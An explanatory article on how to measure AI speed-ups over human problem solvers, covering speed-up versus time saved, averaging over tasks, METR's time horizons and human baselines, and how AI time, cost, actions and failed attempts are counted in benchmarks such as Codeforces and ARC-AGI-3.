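# Measuring how much faster AI systems solve reasoning tasks than people do

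## What does it mean to say that an AI is ten times faster than a person?

AI systems now solve many problems in mathematics, programming and research engineering faster than skilled people do. Researchers usually express the gap as a multiple, the person's time divided by the AI's. Suppose a problem takes an expert 120 minutes and one attempt by an AI takes 10. The AI is then 12 times faster (12x) and has saved 110 of the 120 minutes, or 92%. The multiple doesn't measure how often the AI gets such problems wrong, how long someone needs to check its answer, or how much sooner the person who wanted the answer gets on with their work.

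A reasoning task here is a problem that takes several steps, each depending on the one before, and has an answer that a person or program can check, such as a number, a proof or working code. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, study a typical case: puzzles from a public website that require mathematical insight and programming, and whose solvers submit a single number. There is less evidence from other fields, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls for more extensive evaluations in legal and scientific reasoning. The size of the speed multiple matters because forecasters rely on it. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could accelerate a great deal, but how much depends on which speed the forecast uses. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined this at the AI company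 Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. Forecasts about jobs also depend on which speed is used. METR (2026), in a note on how people choose tasks, discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 80% and so raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. METR suspects that this is too high because people use AI for the tasks where it helps most.

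### Speed-up and time saved

The 12x in the example is an *autonomous speed-up*, which is the time a person takes to solve a task divided by the time an AI takes working alone on the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) are "typically several times faster" than people on the tasks the agents complete. It gives no exact figure because the AI's time varies greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it. Agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up.

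An *assisted speed-up*, which researchers often call uplift, is the time a person needs without AI divided by the time the same kind of person needs with it. The time with AI includes explaining the problem and reading the answer. If the expert spends 10 minutes writing the request, waits 10 minutes and checks the answer for 20, the job takes 40 minutes, and the speed-up falls from 12x to 3x. The gap between the AI's own speed-up and the assisted one can be far wider in practice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares two figures that OpenAI published for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. The announcement reported that frontier models worked at roughly 100x the speed of experts, while the paper reported a speed-up of 1.12x to 1.39x from GPT-5 once an expert reviews the output and redoes whatever fails.

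Either kind of speed-up converts into *time saved*, the share of the original time that nobody needs to spend any more:

$$\text{time saved} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{speed-up}}$$

| Speed-up | What remains of 120 minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 60 minutes | 50% |
| 5x | 24 minutes | 80% |
| 10x | 12 minutes | 90% |
| 12x | 10 minutes | 92% |
| 100x | 1.2 minutes | 99% |

The curve flattens quickly. Going from 2x to 10x frees 48 minutes, going from 10x to 100x frees fewer than 11, and an infinitely fast AI could free only another 1.2. For someone with a single two-hour problem, a dispute over whether the AI is 10x or 100x faster is therefore a dispute about 11 minutes. (Someone with an endless queue of problems should care much more, since at 100x the AI gets through ten times as many of them per hour as at 10x.)

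People most often make mistakes when they express speedups as percentages. The lecture notes *Metrics to Evaluate Performance* use "speedup" only for the ratio of old time to new time, and distinguish it from percentage changes relative to a baseline. An example from METR shows why. A software engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for each pull request but doesn't speed up the documents, so the same work now takes six hours. METR calls this an uplift of 33%, because 8 divided by 6 is 1.33, but the time saved is 25%. Both numbers are correct, but many readers would take "a third faster" to mean that the work takes a third less time.

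A speed-up can also fall below 1. If people take 19% longer with AI, the assisted speed-up is 1/1.19, or 0.84x, and the time saved is minus 19%.

### Averaging over several problems

A study rarely rests on one problem, and how it combines several can change the answer by a large factor. Let the AI attempt a second, longer problem, on which it does less well:

| Problem | Expert | AI | Speed-up |
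|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | 12x |
| Long | 480 minutes | 240 minutes | 2x |
| Both together | 600 minutes | 250 minutes | 2.4x |

The AI was 12x faster than the expert on the short problem and 2x faster on the long one, for an average speed-up of 7x. But the expert took 600 minutes to solve both problems and the AI took 250, so the AI was 2.4x faster overall. If the AI had instead been 2x faster on the short problem and 12x faster on the long one, it would have taken 100 minutes in total, making it 6x faster overall. The average speed-up would still be 7x, because it doesn't account for how long each problem takes.

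This problem is an old one in computer science, where engineers compare machines by running several programs on each. In a worked example in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a new system is 2.6 times faster than the old one if we average the individual speed-ups, but 1.6 times faster if we compare total running times. If we invert the ratios before averaging, the new system comes out 2.6 times slower. The textbook passage *Choosing the Right Mean* has two computers that each look 5.05 times faster than the other, depending on which is the reference. The same result appears if an AI is ten times faster than a person on one problem and ten times slower on another. The AI's average speed-up over the person is (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05, and so is the person's average speed-up over the AI.

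One fix is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes the root, so ratios of 12 and 2 give √(12 × 2), or 4.9x. It leads to the same conclusion whichever side is the reference, but it still ignores task length. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) argues that the choice depends on what one wants to know. The geometric mean is right when a doubling of speed counts the same on every task, long or short, which suits a benchmark whose tasks have no natural weights. When minutes count, the summary has to follow total time, and Nematallah sees little use in converting to ratios first instead of simply adding up the minutes.

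A speed-up calculated from total time can rise surprisingly little when the AI gets much faster on one problem. For example, if an AI has the same speed-up on ten equally long problems and then becomes able to solve one of them instantly, the overall speed-up rises by only 11%, because the other nine still take as long as they did.

Lijo shows how much the method of averaging matters in data on AI. In 2025 METR timed 16 software developers on 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. After the same correction for how long the developers had expected each task to take, they were 19% slower with AI by the geometric mean and 24% slower by total hours. Lijo also constructs a case in which the two measures disagree about the direction. The tool adds 10.5% to the time by the geometric mean but cuts total time by 10.4%, because it slows down the typical task and helps on the long ones. Lijo prefers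 totals because a manager asks how many hours the tool saved. That seems right for anyone who pays for the hours. The geometric mean is a fair measure of how the AI does on a typical problem. The plain average of speed-ups measures neither hours saved nor typical performance, and of the three it most favors a tool with a few spectacular results.

Totals still depend on which tasks go into them. Suppose METR's engineer finishes the original work in six hours and fills the rest of the day with four more pull requests. The whole day's work then takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so the assisted speed-up is now 1.5x, even though the person and the tool are the same.

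### One problem sooner, or many at once

Engineers distinguish latency, the time until one job is done, from throughput, the number of jobs done per hour. The autonomous speed-up of 12x measures latency. But software is easy to copy, and twelve copies of the AI, working on twelve problems of the same kind, would finish them all in 10 minutes. One expert would need 24 hours, so the speed-up in throughput is 144x. That figure partly reflects the comparison of twelve workers with one, since twelve experts would finish in two hours and bring the ratio back to 12x. The number of copies depends on the budget, and adding more doesn't shorten the 10 minutes it takes to get the first answer.

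Running more copies of an AI helps only to the extent that the work can be divided among them. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or copies could each take one. Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A second copy would have to wait for the first, so only latency matters for this kind of task.

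The distinction also complicates measurements of people who work with AI. If a developer starts three agents on three tasks and all three finish an hour later, each task could be counted as taking an hour, or as 20 minutes if the hour is divided among them. METR (2026), in an update on its experiments with developers, judged its own time measurements unreliable for participants who ran several agents at once. Some studies therefore count *active human time*, the time a person spends working on a task, and exclude time when the AI works unattended. This is a sensible measure of human effort, but it doesn't show how long a person has to wait for the result.

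### Why a two-hour time horizon is not a speed

The best-known measure that sets AI against human working time is not a measure of speed at all. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the *time horizon*: the length of task, in human time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, with human times from a second to 30 hours (skilled professionals worked through most of them against the clock). Each AI made about eight attempts at each task. Then they fitted a curve for each AI:

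$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took on the task, and $p_{\text{success}}$ is the chance that the AI solves it. The fit gives the horizon $h$ and $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the AI's chance of success is one half.

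Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and, for simplicity, we use natural logarithms and a $\beta$ of 1. Its chance of success is two thirds on a task that takes people an hour and one third on a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% on a 30-minute task, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, close to the factor of four in this example.

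The formula doesn't include the time the AI takes. An AI that solves two-hour problems in 10 minutes gets the same horizon as one that takes 10 hours, although the autonomous speed-up is 12x for the first and 0.2x for the second. Time does affect the horizon indirectly, because METR limits each run's time and tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so a slow enough AI would run out of time. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Converting this into a research speed-up, the author explains, would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand.

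Even as a measure of difficulty, the horizon is an average over uneven results. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. The newest models also have horizons too long for the test to measure well. METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

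### Making a program run faster

Programmers have long used "speed-up" differently, to mean that a program runs faster after someone has improved it, and several AI benchmarks use the word this way. In one eight-hour task from the collection of Kwa and colleagues, the goal is to make a tool that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times faster. The 30x is the tool's speed-up, and an AI that reached it in one hour would have an autonomous speed-up of 8x. Similarly, The Decoder writes that people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that METR uses as a test. That speed-up is in the training of a small language model.

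METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) involves two kinds of speed-up, in how fast people worked and in how fast their code ran. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight. METR's headline figure of 1.8x is the ratio of these working times (8 divided by 4.4), not the increase in the script's speed. It compares working with one model to working with the other, rather than to working unaided, since everyone in the pilot had an AI to help them.

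## How long do the human problem solvers take?

Calculating how much faster an AI is than a person requires a *human baseline*, the measured or estimated time that a stated group of people needs for a task under stated conditions. Any error in the baseline causes a proportional error in the speed-up. If the expert in the earlier example had needed 40 minutes instead of 120, the same AI would be 4x faster instead of 12x. METR's human times matter especially because the time horizon depends on them, and METR has published a good deal about how it collects them.

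### How METR times people

METR hires contractors, known as baseliners, and times them as they work through its tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, though a degree isn't strictly necessary. According to METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, applicants qualify through a paid sample task.

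The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They can use the internet but not language models, and the clock stops when they take a break. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The pay in the notice is $100 an hour plus two bonuses, which depend on how long people take on average. On a task that takes people two hours on average, anyone who succeeds gets an extra $100, and the fastest of them gets another $200.

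METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. For tasks longer than a minute, Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts to work with, or about three per task. (Their paper puts the total number of attempts at 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so the success rate was somewhere between 51% and 62%.)

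Some of the human times come from other procedures. METR's staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering problems designed to give people and AI equal time budgets. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each problem, and they could use AI tools. METR rates each of these problems at eight hours, and an AI succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight-hour rating is therefore the time METR allowed, and a strong engineer may have reached the passing score well before the eight hours were up. METR had no usable human time for another 21 tasks, so researchers estimated one from informal trial runs and similar tasks.

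Estimates matter most for long tasks. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, it revised the human time for 26 of the existing ones. The new collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the collection has five RE-Bench problems. These are probably the same five, in which case METR has no measured time to a solution for any task this long.

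The same analysis estimates how far human times differ from a task's "true" length, using tasks that several people solved and tasks with both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of individual times fall within 3x of the true length, and 80% of estimates within 4x. So if an AI takes 10 minutes on a problem that one expert solved in 120, the speed-up could easily be from 4x to 36x. Timing more people narrows this range. If their errors are independent, as the analysis assumes, the geometric mean of three times should fall within about 1.8x of the true length 80% of the time.

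METR also suspects that it overestimated the human time for most of its longest tasks, because when estimates are noisy, a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate is too high. For the same reason, an AI's largest speed-ups will tend to be on tasks where the human time was overestimated.

### Whose time should count?

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein wants to measure how long a task takes someone who would normally do it. He thought timing people recruited at random wouldn't give a useful number, because they don't do this kind of work. Filan worried that Rein's approach makes hard problems look easy. A large share of people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes, and someone who knows calculus may need about as long to solve a simple differential equation, although far fewer people can solve one at all. Rein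 replied that METR wants to separate the length of a task from the expertise it requires. AI systems could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but they still struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

A speed-up measured this way therefore compares the AI with someone who already has the training. Anyone else would first need to take a calculus course, so the AI's advantage over them is far larger than the measured speed-up.

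Skill also varies among qualified people. METR expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than its contractors. Motivation and equipment also matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, requires anyone who publishes a human baseline to disclose at least how much time the participants had and what resources they could use. The requirement addresses the concern that people without enough time, good tools or strong incentives will do worse than they could, making the AI look better by comparison. In a speed test, such people would also be slower, which would exaggerate the AI's speed-up.

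Some studies compare the AI with the fastest person instead of a typical one, as Holmes and Schmitt do with their Project Euler puzzles. But the fastest time depends on how many people try. If solvers vary as much as METR's contractors do, the fastest of three will usually take about half as long as a typical solver, and the fastest of a hundred about a seventh as long. A 12x speed-up over the typical solver would then be 6x over the fastest of three and less than 2x over the fastest of a hundred. The fastest time is a reasonable baseline for the claim that an AI beats every human, but a poor guide to how much time most users would save.

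The choice of average also changes the speed-up, even for the same people and times. METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others, and Rein didn't want their times to dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. In a January 2026 note, METR puts the arithmetic mean about 25% higher, which would turn a 12x speed-up into 15x. The arithmetic mean, like total time, is useful to anyone paying for the hours, while the geometric mean is closer to the time a typical solver needs.

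### Contractors and people who know the code

Familiarity with the material can affect solving times far more than the choice of average does. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues (reported bugs and requests) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues and had outside contractors attempt them too. Maintainers graded the contractors' work. A grade of 1 meant the code could be merged as it was, 0.75 that it could be merged despite small flaws, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first.

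| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Contractor's time relative to maintainer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16x |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | about 5.5x |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14x |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6x |

Altogether, the contractors spent 356 minutes on work that took the maintainers 35 minutes. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of issue 9, and the paper has no contractor times for the other two issues. The ratio for issue 8 is probably too low, because the contractor's code still needed changes after 113 minutes. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques used in the codebase.

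If an AI resolved issue 1 in 10 minutes, the speed-up would be 8x for a company that would otherwise hire the contractor, but 0.5x (half as fast) for the maintainer deciding whether to hand over the job. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that its times probably overestimate what experts need in their usual jobs. *Bounty*, a call for new tasks, used a similar standard, based on a decent engineer who knows the programming language but didn't write the code.

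The success rates of AI systems also matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, but the three models in the experiment, all from 2024, didn't complete it once in 30 attempts. Judging by the maintainer's time of five minutes, the issue should have been easy for the models.

All four comparisons involve jobs that took a maintainer 20 minutes or less, so we can't use them to judge how much familiarity helps on longer jobs, where it may help less. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours,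 within the estimate.

This pattern makes sense if people need about as long to get familiar with the code for a short job as for a long one. METR's researchers also watched recordings of 50 attempts at their own tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So speed-ups on short tasks are the most likely to be inflated. But six repairs is a very small sample, and the estimates for engineers who know the code may be wrong.

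### People who fail or run out of time

METR's human times are longer than an insider would need, because the people it timed were less familiar with the work. But METR also drops failed attempts, which makes the times shorter, because people who are slow at a task are more likely to give up or run out of time. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures partly because measuring how a person's chance of success rises with time would take many more attempts. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or quit early if they expected to earn more on another task. When the researchers calculated a time horizon for the contractors as if they were an AI, it was about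 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

A small example shows how much the treatment of failures can matter. Five people attempt a problem with an 8-hour limit. Three finish, in 3, 5 and 7 hours, and the other two run out of time. An AI solves the same problem in 30 minutes.

| Method | Human time | Speed-up |
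|---|---|---|
| Drop the unfinished attempts and take the geometric mean | 4.7 hours | 9x |
| Count them as longer than 8 hours and take the median | 7 hours | 14x |
| Fit an exponential model and take the mean | 10.3 hours | 21x |

The median is the time of the third-fastest person out of five. We know that this is 7 hours without knowing how long the last two would have needed. (If a third person had run out of time, we would know only that the median is more than 8 hours.) The exponential model assumes that someone who hasn't solved the problem yet has the same chance of solving it in the next hour, however long they have already worked. The mean time is then the total number of hours worked divided by the number of solutions:

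$$\frac{3 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 8}{3} = 10.3 \text{ hours}$$

That assumption is crude, since people often need a few hours to make any progress and some would never solve the problem. However, the model's median is 7.2 hours, almost the same as the median in the table. So the gap between 14x and 21x comes mostly from the choice between a median and a mean, since the mean gives more weight to very slow solvers. The gap between 9x and 14x comes mostly from whether we count the two people who didn't finish.

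The time limit also caps the measured speed-up. If only successes count, the human time can't exceed 8 hours, so an AI that takes 30 minutes can't appear more than 16x faster, even on a problem that takes most people a week. A shorter limit lowers the figure further. With a 4-hour limit, only the person who needed 3 hours would have finished, and the measured speed-up would be 6x.

The median and the exponential model are simple forms of survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Rein mentioned survival analysis to Filan as a way to use failed attempts but thought METR would need more people per task. METR expects it to make the measured task lengths longer but hadn't added it to its model by March 2026. Survival analysis requires an assumption about the people who stop, usually that they would otherwise have carried on much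 like everyone else. That assumption is reasonable for someone who runs into a fixed limit. But if contractors quit because they were stuck, they would probably have needed longer than the rest, and even survival analysis would underestimate the human time.

### Is the human sample good enough?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's human times are too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR has only about three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people. Witkin quotes METR's paper on the tasks, which says that most of these people came through METR employees' professional networks and that they sometimes worked outside their specialty. Times from three people in one social circle can't show how long software engineers in general would take, let alone humans. Witkin also argues that hourly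 pay rewards slow work. Only the fastest person gets the speed bonus, so everyone else earns more by taking longer.

The argument about pay seems weak to me in one respect that is easy to check with the advertised rates.

Someone who takes two hours over a task with a two-hour average earns $300 with the bonus for success, or $150 an hour. If they stretch it to three hours, they earn $400, but only $133 an hour. Working slowly therefore earns them more only when they have no other task to move on to. Kwa and colleagues noticed the opposite problem, with people giving up early to get to the next task.

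The objection to the sample is much stronger. METR found that most individual times are within 3x of the true length, but this reflects how much its contractors differ from one another, not how much they differ as a group from engineers elsewhere. METR's confidence intervals don't account for that group difference either, because METR computes them by resampling the tasks and the AI's attempts while keeping the human times fixed.

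METR's main reply is that such errors change the level of the time horizon more than its trend. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every AI's horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, would delay the arrival of AI with a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. METR adds that random errors in the human times barely affected its results, and that even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks take people roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Suppose the times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The longest tasks then really take 1,000 times as long as the shortest, and a doubling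 time of seven months becomes a little over nine.

Witkin disagrees because the errors may be concentrated in long tasks. Specialists might finish those much faster than METR's contractors did, but very short tasks can't get much shorter. In that case, AI capabilities would be growing more slowly than METR measured. The SWE-bench repairs suggest the opposite, since the contractors lost most of their time on the short ones. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days using the benchmark's own time estimates, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. But knowing a codebase isn't the same as being a specialist, so Witkin could still be right about the long tasks.

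In any case, the reply applies only to the trend. A speed-up depends on the human times themselves, so if they are twice as long as they should be, every speed-up calculated from them is doubled too.

METR's January 2026 note reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025. In METR's figures from that month, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 2.4 doublings. If people really need only half as long for the tasks near the top of that range, the increase was about 1.4 doublings. METR later tried capping every task at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10–15%. This suggests that a few wildly overestimated tasks aren't responsible for the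 long horizons, but the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task rated at six.

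## How should the AI's time, failures and checking be counted?

The speed-up also depends on the AI's time, which is no easier to define than the human's. In the running example, the AI spends 10 minutes on a problem that takes an expert 120, but with a slower provider it might spend 30. The 10 minutes also exclude any earlier failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the answer. METR's statement that agents are typically several times faster than people excludes failures too, because it covers only tasks the agents complete.

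### Minutes, tokens, actions and money

Wall-clock time is the time between the request and the answer, including any time the AI spends running programs or loading web pages. It's the right measure for someone who is waiting, but it depends on the hardware and on how many other requests share it. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five openly available models on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Counting failed runs and timeouts, the average time per task ranged from 7.7 minutes for Gemma 4 31B to 51 minutes for Qwen3.6-27B, although both ran on eight chips of the same type. Moving Qwen from one chip to eight cut its time by only 22%, because the chips have to exchange data and the AI still has to wait for its tools one call at a time.

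Wall-clock time also doesn't reflect how many attempts run in parallel. An AI that makes 100 attempts at once and submits the best one takes little longer than one that makes a single attempt.

Counting the tokens an AI generates avoids some of these problems, because the count doesn't change with the provider's speed and includes every parallel attempt. This makes tokens useful for comparing how much work one model does on different problems, as Holmes and Schmitt do with Project Euler puzzles. To turn tokens into minutes, we need to know how fast the model generates them. At 100 tokens a second, 60,000 tokens take 10 minutes, and at 20 a second they take 50. A token count also leaves out the time an AI spends waiting. If it writes a short script that runs for three hours, the count barely changes. And since people don't generate tokens, there is no human count to compare with the AI's.

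Cost lets us compare people with AI, using an expert's wages and the AI's bill. It also accounts for parallel attempts, since each one adds to the bill. However, providers can change their prices when the work stays the same, and a $2 answer could arrive in a minute or the next morning. Sometimes a cost figure is mostly a measure of time. Zeinali and colleagues calculated costs from hardware rental prices, and all five of their models cost between 7 and 11 cents a minute. Two of them, GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, each took about 22 minutes and cost just under $2 per task, but GPT-OSS used 68% less energy than GLM 5.2.

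Counting actions, such as moves in a game or commands in a terminal, works for both people and AIs and doesn't depend on the hardware. But the count leaves out the time spent thinking before each action, which can be a second or an hour.

### How OpenAI gave o3 a contest time

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, gives people more points for solving a problem sooner, so OpenAI needed to give its o3 model a time to work out how it would rank there. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company simulated 12 past contests. o3 generated 1,162 candidate solutions per problem, and a scoring system chose up to ten to submit. When one passed, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed submissions.

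In effect, o3 was credited with the speed of a typical successful contestant. Its rating of 2724, in the 99.8th percentile, therefore reflects which problems it solved and how many failed submissions it made, but not how fast it was. The method may also have been generous on the hardest problems, because only very strong contestants solve those, so the median solver is unusually good.

OpenAI chose this method to reduce the advantage o3 has over people because it can work on every problem at once. The alternative was to use o3's real thinking time. With enough chips to run all the candidates in parallel, each problem would take roughly as long as its slowest candidate. OpenAI expected this to produce a higher rating but didn't publish that rating.

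Suppose each candidate takes 10 minutes and a good contestant needs an hour. By elapsed time, o3 is 6 times faster. But the 1,162 candidates add up to about 194 hours of AI time, so by total time o3 is about 194 times slower. Both figures are legitimate, but the first requires enough hardware to run 1,162 copies of the model at once.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test against a real contest clock. The researchers ran a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time limits, internet restrictions and submission limits as the contestants. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600 and the best contestant scored 498.27, though the result is unofficial because the organizers didn't supervise the run. This is stronger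 evidence than o3's borrowed times, since the system had to finish within the contest. But the olympiad gives no points for finishing early, so we can't tell from the score how much faster the system was than the contestants.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. Its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, compares people and AIs by the number of actions they need (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count.

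Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median, such as the third-best of five. If that person needed $h$ actions and the AI needed $a$, the AI's score for completing the level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

This is the official scoring rule as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing such games, reproduces it. (The foundation's own paper also describes a cap of 115%, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%.)

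Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions heavily penalizes wasted moves. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation ends a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, mainly to save money, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last makes up 5/15. A 40% score for such a game could come from an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck, or from one that finishes all five with 58% more actions than people need.

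The rule works well for the foundation's purpose, which is to measure how efficiently an AI learns something new, but it has two problems as a measure of speed. An AI reaches the maximum score once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, so the score can't show a large advantage. An AI could also think for hours between moves and still get the maximum score, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes.

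Action counts avoid the problem of provider speed, but they still depend on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers had built for playing such games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

### Failed attempts

Whatever the unit, counting only successful runs makes the AI look faster than it is. It leaves out the time spent on failures and limits the comparison to problems that suit the AI. For example, Zeinali and colleagues report that when GLM 5.2 produced work at least as good as that of an expert using AI, it took about 84% less time, a speed-up of about 6x. That figure excludes the tasks on which its work was worse.

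A better measure is time per success, which is all the time spent on a problem, including failed attempts, divided by the number of correct solutions. If each attempt takes $a$ minutes on average and succeeds with probability $p$, we can work out the expected time $T$ until the first success. The first attempt takes $a$ minutes. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and we are back where we started, with another $T$ minutes to go:

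$$T = a + (1-p)\,T \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{a}{p}$$

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same formula to money, dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. In the running example, if half of the 10-minute attempts work, the time per success is 20 minutes and the speed-up is 6x instead of 12x. If one attempt in ten works, the time per success is 100 minutes and the speed-up is 1.2x, and if fewer than one in twelve works, the expert is faster.

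This assumes that failures take as long as successes. If a successful attempt takes 10 minutes but a failed one runs for 30 before it hits a limit, the average attempt at $p = 0.5$ takes 20 minutes and the time per success is 40 minutes. The AI is then 3x faster than the expert, but timing only the successes would give 12x.

The formula also assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, which is often false. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Retrying those would take forever, and *Cost-of-Pass* treats the cost as infinite when $p$ is zero. It's therefore a mistake to put a benchmark's average success rate into the formula. Suppose an AI takes 10 minutes per attempt, always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its time per success is 10 minutes on the first half and infinite on the others,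 but using its average success rate of 50% would give 20 minutes for every problem.

Finally, the formula assumes that checking an answer takes no time and is always right, so that we know immediately when to stop. Programming contests nearly meet this assumption because a computer tests each submission, but they limit the number of submissions. In the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI's o1-ioi system generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each problem, could submit 50, and scored 213 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, enough for a gold medal. Many of the better solutions were already among the candidates, but the system had failed to identify them.

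o3 was sometimes much better at choosing. On one Codeforces problem, only 6 of its 1,162 candidates were correct, and the first one it submitted was among them. At 10 minutes per candidate, the time per success would still be 32 hours, since the AI had to generate about 194 candidates for each correct one. A good method of selection saves submissions, but it doesn't save the time that went into the wrong candidates.

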